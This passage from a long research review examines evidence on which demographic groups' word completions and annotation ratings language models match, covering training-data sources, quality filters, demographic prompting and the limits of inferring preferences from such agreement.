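As the model improves, q rises and the gap grows in proportion to the average score. The cased BERT models fit this pattern, since their gap stayed at about 10 percent of the average, but the gaps for GPT-2 and ELECTRA shrank as their scores rose. This comparison is rough because P@1 depends on a group's pooled list, not on individual answers.

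### Who wrote the training text

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training text explains the good match with young white men who have less education. They note that this group is known to contribute the most to Wikipedia and social media, which developers often use for training. In the press release, Søgaard calls this explanation an educated guess and says that most of the training data comes from social media.

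That description is wrong for BERT and GPT-2. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of 7,185 self-published novels. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit users chose the pages but usually did not write them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined a public reconstruction of this collection in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They found that British and American news organizations such as the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* were among the largest sources, and that 1 percent of the sites supplied 75 percent of the documents.

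Gururangan and colleagues also gathered earlier findings on who produces these kinds of text:

| Source | Findings |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | A persistent gender imbalance among editors, fewer editors from rural areas, and most of the content from a small number of people |
| Reddit | In 2016, 71% of users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29 |
| US newsrooms | In 2018, racial minorities made up 17% of staff, compared with 37% of the population |
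| US book publishing | In a 2020 survey, Black people made up 5% of the industry |

They conclude that the usual sources favor men, white people and communities of higher socioeconomic status. This fits the poor match with young non-white men and the good match with white men. It doesn't obviously fit the best-matched group, whose members all had less than 16 years of schooling. If models simply reflected the people who wrote their training text, one would expect them to match university graduates better. This objection is not decisive, because the next two groups rank almost as high and could include graduates.

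The link between authors and completions is also less direct than the conjecture implies. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, distinguish dialect, which depends on who is speaking, from register, which depends on the situation. A young man who edits an encyclopedia writes in an encyclopedic register, so his edits may reveal little about how he would finish the sentence about Cal.

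People's cloze answers also differ from web text in general. Jacobs and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Smith and Levy in which people gave more concrete and familiar words than word sequences from the web predicted. A group could therefore match a model well because its members answer in a style close to edited prose, even if they wrote none of the training text.

Grieve and colleagues nevertheless argue that a model always represents the variety of language in its training text, and that it should predict a group's language less accurately if that text contains too little of it. This theoretical argument is plausible, but they did not test it by changing whose writing a model was trained on.

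*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) did vary the amount of training text. It trained a small classifier to predict an author's age or gender from the internal representations of various models. The average score rose by 2.6 points between the models trained on 1 million and 10 million words, by 2.0 points between 10 million and 100 million, and by 0.3 points between 100 million and 1 billion. It rose by another 8.6 points with the original RoBERTa base, which was trained on about 30 billion words. That model was developed separately, so the amount of text may not explain all of the last increase.

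Models thus learn information about who wrote a text, though more slowly than they learn grammar. But a model's representations can distinguish men's writing from women's without the model favoring either when it fills in a blank. Lauscher and colleagues measured what a classifier could extract from the representations and did not test which words the models preferred.

### What data filters remove

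Developers rarely use all the text they collect. Many train a classifier to select "high-quality" pages, and this filtering can remove some people's writing more often than others'.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and the reconstructed GPT-2 collection from random pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

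Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, the average quality score was about 1 point higher for every 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, and also for every doubling of home values. A completely rural county would score about 7 points lower than an otherwise similar, completely urban one. Together, the factors in the regression explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

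Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, and the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on web pages whose creators describe themselves. Some of the quality filters acted like topic filters, and some tools for identifying English overlooked English pages from certain parts of the world.

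To cause a cloze gap, a filter on training text would have to remove a group's distinctive word choices along with its topics. A filter that removes rural students' articles about school events, for example, does not necessarily change which word a model prefers in a sentence about bees. Filters that delete pages containing listed "bad words" seem more likely to remove distinctive word choices. Gururangan and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues found such filters disproportionately exclude text by and about minority groups.

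Unfiltered text would not be neutral either. Baack (2024) describes biases in how Common Crawl collects pages and disputes that it gives models a representative sample.

Gururangan and colleagues measured a filter's behavior directly in their school newspaper study, but the link they found with wealth and education is a correlation between places. They did not train models on filtered and unfiltered text to see whose completions each would match. GPT-3 was not among the 17 models in the English cloze study, so its filter cannot explain the gaps found there.

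### Which readers a model resembles

Researchers can also use reading times to study which people a model resembles. Readers tend to spend longer on a word to which a model gives a low probability. Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, tested whether this relationship is equally strong for everyone. They used data from 61 native German speakers who had also taken 13 psychological tests, and predictions from five models: two German versions of GPT-2, two of Llama 2 and one of Mixtral.

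For each test, Haller and colleagues divided the readers at the median score and measured how much a model's predictions improved estimates of each half's reading times. With all five models, one of the measures, surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability), improved the estimates more for readers with smaller vocabularies. They conclude that the models resemble readers with lower verbal intelligence.

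A simpler explanation is possible. Haller and colleagues also found that readers with higher scores on most of the tests slowed down less at unexpected words. The improvement in fit from adding surprisal is roughly:

improvement ≈ β² × variance of surprisal / (2 × unexplained variance of reading times)

Here β is the increase in reading time for each unit of surprisal. If one group slows down half as much as another, the improvement is a quarter as large, even if the model's probabilities are equally good for both groups. The result may therefore reflect how strongly people react to unexpected words rather than how well the model's probabilities match their expectations.

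The models also do not consistently resemble one type of reader. For all five models, surprisal worked better for readers who scored low on operation span, a test of working memory, while the entropy of the model's predictions worked better for those who scored high. Other results varied by model. For example, only Llama 2 7B and Mixtral had surprisal values that worked significantly better for readers with lower scores on two tests of cognitive control.

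The smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times best overall, and larger models did worse, but larger Pythia models matched cloze answers better. So larger models can be more or less like people, depending on whether people are reading or completing sentences.

### Adapting a model to its speakers

If the right completion depends on the speaker, developers could tell the model something about that person. In *LMSOC*, Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi (2021) did this with place and time. They represented each city as a list of numbers, with similar lists for nearby cities, and added it to the words that BERT received. They then trained the model on 10 million tweets from 10 American cities.

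In one test, models completed "I reside in the state of ___" for speakers in 50 cities, including many absent from the training data. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct state was 0.28 for ordinary BERT and 0.78 for the adapted model. When the models had to name the most popular football team in the speaker's state, the scores were 0.03 and 0.15. Replacing each city's location with an arbitrary code gave a score of 0.41 for states and no improvement over ordinary BERT for teams, partly because a code is useless for a city that wasn't in the training data.

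This experiment shows that information about a speaker can change a model's completions in the intended direction. But the expected answers were facts about places, such as which state San Diego is in, so the result doesn't show whether people who live in the same place prefer the same ordinary words. Kulkarni and colleagues scored the model against the expected state or team, not against what residents wrote, and did not test age, gender or ethnicity.

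In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) gave multilingual BERT extra training on Trustpilot reviews in English, German, French and Danish. The model had to fill in masked words and also predict either the author's gender (man or woman) or age group (under 35 or over 45). As a control, they trained another copy on the same reviews without the demographic task.

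The table gives average F1 scores for identifying a review's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) after training with gender. F1 is an accuracy measure that runs here from 0 to 100. The scores for demographic training come from the version that predicted gender from individual masked words.

| Training of multilingual BERT | Mixed reviews | Women's reviews | Men's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
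| No extra training | 67.0 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Reviews only | 68.0 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Reviews and author's gender | 68.6 | 69.4 | 67.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training on more reviews. The gap between women's and men's reviews shrank from 2.7 points to 2.3 with ordinary training and to 2.4 with the gender task, so the demographic information did not narrow it further.

Hung and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-language BERT models, which had less to gain from extra training in the language. The gender task then improved sentiment results by about half a point over ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The age task did worse than ordinary training. Their combined analysis still found some benefit from gender and none from age, but they describe the overall effect of demographics as negligible.

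These results weaken the idea that telling a model about an author's group is enough to teach it the group's language. The experiment tested classification, so the idea could still hold for completions. Zhang and colleagues mention more encouraging work by Stoop and van den Bosch (2014), who saved people keystrokes by adapting word prediction to their sociolect.

A more recent approach uses demographics selectively. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes a hate speech classifier that is trained on text alone and then frozen. A second component learns to correct its predictions using the demographics of the people who labeled the comments. Each example has the weight (1 − ρ) + ρα, where α is meant to be higher when the classifier is uncertain from the text. At ρ = 0 every example counts equally, and at higher values the second component learns mainly from unclear cases.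 For cloze tests, a similar method would not change "sour" in the sentence about the baby and would concentrate on sentences where people disagree.

### Reweighting the training text

Søgaard proposes a remedy in the press release. Adding more data will not help, he argues, but developers could change the training algorithm to give more importance to text that reflects a balanced population. The simplest version would give each text a weight according to its author's group:

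weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the training text

If a group made up 15 percent of the population but wrote 5 percent of the text, each of its texts would count three times. Grieve and colleagues recommend a related approach, in which developers assemble training text that represents the different varieties of a language from the start.

Both proposals require knowing who wrote the text. Web pages rarely include their authors' age, ethnicity or education, and Gururangan and colleagues turned to school newspapers partly because the usual training collections lack this information. Guessing these traits from the writing would favor authors who write the way a classifier expects their group to write.

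Weighting a small group's texts heavily in training could also make a model match people's answers less well. Counting a text three times is much like including it three times, and Pythia models generally matched people's answers better when developers had removed duplicates from the training text. Developers might therefore need more texts from a small group, not just heavier weights on the texts they have.

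Reweighting would narrow the gaps only if authorship caused them. Researchers could test this with the Trustpilot data, which include the author's gender for about 1.35 million American reviews set aside for extra training. They could train two copies of the same model, one on women's reviews and one on men's, and compare each with the completions that women and men gave for the 3,085 sentences. Both copies would need equal numbers of reviews on each topic, since women reviewed clothing stores more often than men did and electronics less often. If each copy moved toward the completions of its own authors' gender, that would be direct evidence for the training-text explanation. The data could not test that explanation for ethnicity or education, which Trustpilot's records do not cover.

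## Whose judgments newer models reproduce

The demographic cloze studies covered only base models from 2018 to 2020. Most of the evidence on instruction-tuned models comes from a different task, in which researchers ask a model and a group of annotators to rate how polite or offensive the same email or comment is, then compare the ratings. Many such studies have appeared since 2023, because researchers increasingly use models in place of paid annotators and want to know whose judgments the models reproduce.

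### Ratings and completions

People and models choose a rating from a short list that the researcher fixed in advance, so no answer is missing from a model's vocabulary. The ratings are also ordered. If a person rates a comment 4, a model that rates it 3 is closer than one that rates it 1, whereas "run" and "bark" are just two wrong ways to finish the sentence about Cal.

Ratings and completions measure different things. People produce words in a cloze task, while in a rating task they evaluate words somebody else wrote. Two people who both complete a sentence with "mug" may disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Ratings also depend on how people use the scale, so two groups can rank comments in the same order but give different ratings because one group avoids the top of the scale. Developers also train chat models to avoid offensive content, which could easily affect how those models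 rate it, but they have no comparable reason to influence whether a model writes "cup" or "mug".

### A score for ordered answers

Much of this research uses a score from an earlier study of survey opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, apply the same score to ratings of text. One of their examples is a Reddit comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies, which four men and four women rated for offensiveness:

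| | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The average rating is the same for the men and the women, so a comparison of averages would find the model equally close to both. The score instead measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one row into another. This quantity is called the earth mover's distance (EMD). For a scale with K points:

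EMD = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

P(k) is the total probability the model gives to ratings of k or lower, and Q(k) is the share of people who gave such a rating. A perfect match scores 1, and two distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0. In the example, the EMD is 0.97 steps for the men, which gives Llama a score of 0.76, and 1.45 steps for the women, which gives it 0.64.

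Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The base model davinci had a similarity score of 0.801 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning at least $100,000. For text-davinci-003, a tuned model, the order reversed, with scores of 0.692 and 0.708. All nine models matched people aged 65 and over poorly. The people whose feedback OpenAI had used for an earlier tuned model were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, but Santurkar and colleagues could not establish that this caused the shift. The tuned model scored lower overall because it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, while the members of any real group disagree.

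### Twenty-three models without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues tested models from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven of them come in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, and one more is available only in tuned form, which makes 23. The human ratings come from existing datasets:

| Rating | Texts | Number of texts | Number of ratings | Annotators |
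|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1,992 | 11,355 | 237 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 12,489 | 251 |
| Politeness | Workplace emails | 3,718 | 23,896 | 483 |

There were 971 annotators and 47,740 ratings, although the paper gives a total of 43,402 ratings. The researchers left out categories with too few annotators, including non-binary people, Hispanic people and those who had not finished high school.

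When the prompt doesn't identify who is answering, the models match white annotators best. The gap between white and Black annotators averages 0.089 for the base models and 0.047 for the tuned ones. Multiplying these gaps by four converts them to distances on the rating scale, equivalent to moving about 36 and 19 percent of the probability by one step. Gender gaps average less than 0.01.

When the three tasks are combined, every model is closest to people with a college degree. All 12 tuned models are also closest to college graduates on politeness, but 9 of them are closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness. All 12 match white annotators better than Black annotators on politeness and intimacy, while 9 do on offensiveness. Half of the tuned models match Asian annotators best on politeness.

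Base and tuned models differ most in which age group they match best. Base models are generally closest to the oldest group, people in their sixties, while most tuned models are closest to the youngest, people aged 18 to 24.

### Unequal numbers of annotators

The average text has about six to eight ratings, and often just one comes from a Black or Asian annotator. The word lists in the English cloze study had a similar problem, because larger groups had longer lists and were easier to match.

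Suppose the members of a group use all five ratings equally often, and a model gives each rating a probability of 20 percent. The model scores 1 against a very large sample of the group, but averages 0.60 against one randomly chosen member, because that person gives a single rating while the model spreads its probability over all five. A model that puts all its probability on the middle rating averages 0.70 in both cases. The number of annotators therefore affects the scores of base models, which spread their probability widely, much more than those of tuned models, which usually concentrate it on one or two ratings.

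Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text, recalculating the gaps, and averaging the results over 20 draws. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed direction. The gaps also shrank in the tuned models, but all 12 still matched white annotators better than Black ones. The education gap reversed in two of them.

Another check counted only whether a model's most probable rating was the group's most common one. The base models' gaps largely closed again, while the tuned models' racial gaps mostly grew. Good evidence therefore shows that tuned models match white annotators' ratings more closely, though how much more closely is uncertain. For base models, even the direction of the gap is less certain. The drop from 0.089 to 0.047 is not evidence that tuning makes models fairer, because much of the larger figure reflects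 how many people rated each text.

### The racial gap in other studies

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of group averages by comparing models with individual people. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate comments and emails from POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens built to study how annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings. They estimated how each demographic attribute changed the distance between a person's rating and the model's, holding the others constant.

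The models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points per year of age, which would add up to roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Gender had no significant effect. Schäfer and colleagues describe these effects as small, and demographics explained little of the variation in distance.

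They also report that people without a high school diploma were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the models on politeness than more educated people were. But this group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings, equivalent to three or four people at the average number of ratings per person. Among education levels with more ratings, the models were closest to college graduates, and about 0.1 points closer to them than to people with only a high school diploma.

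*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the same dataset and found that they matched white annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones. Most of the models were also slightly closer to women on politeness. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because two of Occhipinti and colleagues' three tasks also come from POPQUORN. Much of the agreement between the papers therefore rests on the same few hundred people, just as the results for all 17 models in the English cloze study rest on one set of participants. The intimacy ratings come from a different dataset, so the racial gap there is more independent evidence.

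In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined five datasets containing 219,359 ratings of offensive or hateful language to find out which gaps hold more widely. They correlated the ratings of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with each group's average rating. Only the gap between white and Black annotators had the same direction in every dataset that included both groups. The models' ratings correlated more with women's in four datasets and more with men's in the fifth.

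Group size could explain part of the racial gap here too, since an average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's rating. If two people's ratings of the same comment have a correlation of ρ, and a model would have a correlation of r with the average of an unlimited number of people, its expected correlation with the average of n people is:

r(n) = r × √[nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

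In POPQUORN, a comment has about six ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. With r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3 for both groups, the formula gives correlations of 0.68 for white annotators and 0.44 for Black annotators, close to GPT-4o mini's actual 0.67 and 0.42. The close fit proves little because the values of r and ρ are assumed, but the calculation shows that a gap of this size can arise even if the model matches both groups equally well.

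Alipour and colleagues also analyzed individual ratings, which avoids this problem, and found a much smaller gap. At an overall agreement rate of 60 percent, their estimates imply that the models agreed with Black annotators about 2 or 3 percentage points less often than with white annotators, and with Asian annotators about 3 or 4 points less often.

In the same analysis, gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in agreement (measured by pseudo-R²). That rose to 21.3 percent when the researchers added the rating itself, how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the annotator found texts offensive, and how closely the annotator agreed with others of the same gender and ethnicity. Models agreed less often with annotators on texts that divided people, and more often with those who were quick to take offense. A group can therefore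 look poorly matched because its members rated harder texts. But these factors did not account for the racial gap, which was slightly larger for Black annotators after the adjustment. Alipour and colleagues conclude that demographics matter but explain only a fraction of the disagreement.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared three models with individual annotators in four datasets and found that a model's estimated probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The models agreed more with white annotators in both POPQUORN tasks but more with non-white annotators in NLPositionality, where Alipour and colleagues had found the highest correlation for white people. The two papers group annotators differently and use different measures, and either difference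 could explain the conflicting results. Brown and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with college graduates on politeness and less on offensiveness, the same reversal that Occhipinti and colleagues found in most tuned models.

### Too few people to detect a gap

Some of these inconsistencies may reflect small samples. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used the DICES dataset, in which 112 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, so no group had harder texts than another. The 112 people belong to 10 groups by race and gender, or about 11 people per group.

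Movva and colleagues shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times to see how much GPT-4's correlation with groups of each size would vary by chance. All 10 real correlations fell within the range of the shuffled ones. But for a random group the size of the Latina group, 99 percent of the correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.64, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of several hundredths. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4 matches all groups equally. Nobody has yet run a similar test on the English cloze data.

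They also found that agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within groups as across the whole sample. The correlation between a person's ratings and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all annotators, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. Race and gender therefore do little to predict how well GPT-4 will match a particular person. They also did little to predict how often people in the English cloze study agreed with the majority.

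Small groups also limit a newer test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly replaces one person's rating of each item with a model's and measures how much agreement among the raters falls. By default, a model passes if the data show that it raises disagreement by less than 10 percent. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. But the replaced rating can come from any annotator, so a model can pass without matching a smaller group. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group whose perspective matters. This requires at least three ratings per item from that group, and many texts in the data that Occhipinti and colleagues used have only one from a Black or Asian annotator.

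Two other papers suggest that gaps of this kind are small and depend on the model. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' and people's judgments of what is reasonable in law. Clear demographic differences were rare on individual questions, but the researchers detected small ones when they combined questions and models. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studies content moderation across groups defined by gender, age and world region, and reports that the groups whose judgments were closest to a model's varied by model.

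### Asking a model to answer as a group member

If a model matches one group better by default, an obvious remedy is demographic prompting, or telling the model to answer as a member of a named group. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" and calculated how much closer the model came to that group's ratings:

Δs = s with the profile − s without the profile

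Profiles brought base models closer to every group on average. For tuned models, the average change was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought tuned models closer to white people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education. They moved the models further from women, Asian people, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people, for whom the score fell by 0.033. On offensiveness, the score fell by 0.074 for Black people and by 0.087 for Black women. Larger tuned models generally matched people better, but size had almost no relationship with how much a profile helped.

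The losses seem more robust than the gains. When a second version of the prompt had the model describe its own background in a short interview, profiles made tuned models worse for all 16 groups, including white people and men, but still improved base models for all 16. By contrast, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that an interview format helped tuned models match groups' survey answers and reduced stereotyping in self-descriptions. The best wording may therefore differ between opinions and ratings, or between models.

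A model can score higher without having taken on a group's perspective. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any profile that raised the ratings would improve the match. A better test is whether the difference in ratings between two profiles resembles the difference between the two groups. The table shows these differences on the same scale, calculated from the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues publish. In the first three rows, a positive number means that Black people, or models with a Black profile, gave higher ratings than their white counterparts.

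| Difference in rating | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Black minus white, intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Black minus white, politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |

Base models reproduce the racial difference in offensiveness ratings almost exactly, and tuned models exaggerate it by about half. Tuned models also treat women as more easily offended than men, although men and women in the data gave nearly identical ratings. Both kinds of model reverse the racial difference in politeness ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles push tuned models toward a stereotype of the group. The offensiveness results support this well, but the intimacy ratings are a partial exception.

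Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, because the base and tuned versions of the 11 models compared share a family and size. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because tuned models received the question in a chat format and base models received it as plain text, and "instruction tuning" covers several kinds of training. Occhipinti and colleagues call instruction tuning a possible source.

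As a control, Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude profiles with irrelevant details such as a height, a zodiac sign and a house number. These profiles changed the ratings about as much as demographic profiles did, and sometimes more, though particular details had no consistent effect. Some of the effect of any profile may therefore come simply from adding text.

Other studies find demographic prompting unreliable. Sun and colleagues report that naming Black people in the prompt made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting their politeness ratings. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes with five models. On politeness, four of the five did best with no profile. On toxicity, four improved with a suitable profile, and agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes. The peak may be partly due to selection,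 because they compare the best result for each number of attributes. With eight attributes, there are 56 ways to choose three and only one way to use them all.

Data from real people seem to help more than demographic prompts. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from demographic prompts on three opinion surveys. They used some of the human answers to learn a correction for the models' probabilities. The correction improved the match between models' and people's answers in about 95 percent of the settings tested, but worsened it for some groups.

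### Ratings and completions compared by attribute

| Attribute | Completions, base models | Ratings and opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Best match with one group of young white men, worst with young non-white men, poor with older white people | White annotators usually ahead of Black annotators; results for Asian annotators vary |
| Gender | No consistent difference | Little difference, in varying directions |
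| Education | Best-matched group has less than 16 years | College graduates ahead on politeness, often behind on offensiveness |
| Age | Best-matched group is under 38 | Base models closest to the oldest group, most tuned models to the youngest |

In both the rating studies and the English cloze study, models matched white people more closely in some way, but the studies compared different groups. The rating studies compared all white annotators with all Black annotators. The English cloze study combined everyone else into its non-white groups, and the advantage for white people did not extend to older white people. None of these rating studies compared native with non-native speakers, so they have no bearing on the four-language cloze results.

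The results for education conflict, even among base models. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested leaned toward less educated people, as the cloze models did, while the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to college graduates on all three tasks. Group size may be part of the reason, since college graduates gave more of the POPQUORN ratings than any other education group and base models score higher against groups with more annotators. Group size is much less of a problem in the Pew surveys, which typically had thousands of respondents. But it cannot easily explain why most tuned models favor college graduates on politeness and less educated people on offensiveness. It seems more likely that education affects the two judgments differently, and it may affect word choice in yet another way.

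*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN differ more by age than by the other attributes it examines. The cloze models were base models, so they are most comparable to the base models in the rating study, which leaned toward people in their sixties rather than the young. However, Occhipinti and colleagues used ten-year age brackets for people over 50 and brackets of five to seven years for everyone else. Wider brackets will usually contain more annotators per text, which again raises base models' scores. Intimacy was the only task where the oldest bracket did not lead. There, the base models were split between ages 50 to 59 and 18 to 24, which are also wider than the brackets in between. The apparent conflict over age could therefore come largely from how the researchers drew the groups.

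## Whether matching a group's words means encoding its preferences or serving it better

Suppose a larger study with equal groups confirmed that a model matches young white men's completions more often than anyone else's. Someone might conclude that the model has young white men's preferences and works best for them. That conclusion depends on four further premises, and each could be false even if the gap is real:

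1. The first word a person gives expresses one of that person's preferences.
2. The probabilities a model assigns to words are its preferences.
3. If a model agrees more with one group than with others, it has learned that group's preferences in particular.
4. If a model agrees less often with a group's words, it serves that group less well.

### What a person's first word expresses

A University of Copenhagen press release gives the example "I closed the door to my ___", which people can complete differently for several reasons. People who write "flat" and "apartment" may mean the same kind of home and differ only in vocabulary, while people who write "dorm" and "garage" may use both words in the same way but live in different circumstances. A student who would much rather have a garage can still write "dorm". Kulkarni and colleagues give a similar example, "I enjoyed the ____ game this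 weekend", where the answer depends heavily on where the speaker is from.

The way people complete a sentence may not reveal their values. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, distinguish a culture's practices, such as its foods and festivals, from its values, which they define as preferences for certain states of affairs. One example is whether people put the individual or the community first. A completion about a door would rarely reveal such a preference, and even one about morals may not. Most people complete "The mother was against swearing, calling it a ___" with "sin", but they are describing the mother's opinion, and someone who swears constantly could give the same answer.

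Researchers in this area sometimes use "preference" loosely. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) describes the English study as a comparison with groups' "linguistic preferences", and then as a measure of agreement on the "most likely word". The participants had only given the first word that came to mind. A person may think of "dorm" first but consider "room" more likely and like "bedroom" best.

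A first word can still express a preference in a narrow sense. Someone who repeatedly writes "sofa" where others write "couch" prefers the word "sofa". Choices between words with the same meaning would be good evidence of such preferences. The English scores mix these choices with differences in circumstances, and Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two.

### What a model's probabilities express

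A base model's probability for a word estimates how likely that word is to come next in text like its training data. When the model gives "run" a 12 percent chance in the sentence about Cal, it is making a prediction, not expressing a wish that Cal will run. The same model can also predict people who disagree with one another. Given the first half of a speech by a pacifist or a general, it should favor the words that speaker would use.

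The argument goes wrong if "preference" means word choice in the premises and values in the conclusion. One could defend the premise by defining a system's preference as whatever it chooses more often. By that definition, RoBERTa base does prefer "swarm" to "hive" in the sentence about bees. But saying that a model encodes a group's preferences would then mean only that it tends to choose the same words as the group, which is what the cloze test measured.

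The defense is more plausible for instruction-tuned models, because developers train them toward answers that people rate well, so the models' probabilities partly reflect what those people approved of. But a real preference should stay the same when the request is reworded, and the variety of GPT-4o's completions depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request.

### Whose words produce a match

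A model trained only on one group's writing can match another group better. Hamberger and colleagues found that nearly all of the older adults they tested completed "The bar window had a neon ___" with "sign", but only about half of the younger adults did. Suppose a model trained only on younger adults' writing learned their completions perfectly. Its first choice would still be "sign", so it would match the older adults better.

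Closer agreement with one group is better evidence of the kind of text a model learned from when the groups have different favorite words and give about equally varied answers. For "How much can I buy for a ___", older British people wrote "pound" and older Americans wrote "dollar", with similar agreement within each group. A model that answers "dollar" has probably learned more from text about American prices, though people who aren't American may have written that text. Researchers could rescore the English data using only such sentences, but few may qualify if the groups mostly share their favorite words.

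### Stereotypes and completion gaps

A completion gap does not necessarily mean that a model is prejudiced. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argue more generally that a model's stereotypes (association bias) can be independent of whether it performs equally well for users from different groups (empirical fairness).

Their thought experiment divides a population into northerners, easterners, southerners and westerners. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word. Southerners, for example, use "northern" this way, while northerners never use the word. A program that learns to recognize positive and negative sentences will associate "northern" with negative ones. If developers remove that association, the program gets worse at classifying southerners' sentences and no better at classifying northerners'.

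Removing a stereotype about a group therefore improves performance for its members only if they use the relevant words more often than other people do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues cite evidence that group members often do not. Democrats on Twitter, for instance, mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. The main exception they discuss is slurs that the target group has reclaimed.

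They also compared three measures of gender stereotypes with the gap between men and women on the English cloze data for 13 of the 17 models, a gap that Zhang and colleagues had not published. P@1 differed by 0.07 to 1.63 points, about 0.8 on average, apparently in men's favor for all but one model. The averages for men and women counted every demographic subgroup equally, whether it had 2 members or 51. A random error of 1.6 points in each subgroup's score would be enough to produce the median gap among the 16 groups, and it would give the difference between men and women a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The data are therefore weak evidence that the models match men better.

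Cabello and colleagues conclude that stereotypes and performance gaps are uncorrelated, but they give only the direction of each correlation. The correlations between the size of the P@1 gap and the three stereotype measures, calculated from their published figures, lie between −0.04 and 0.19. With only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, so the data cannot show that stereotypes and performance gaps are unrelated in practice. The thought experiment is enough to show that one does not imply the other.

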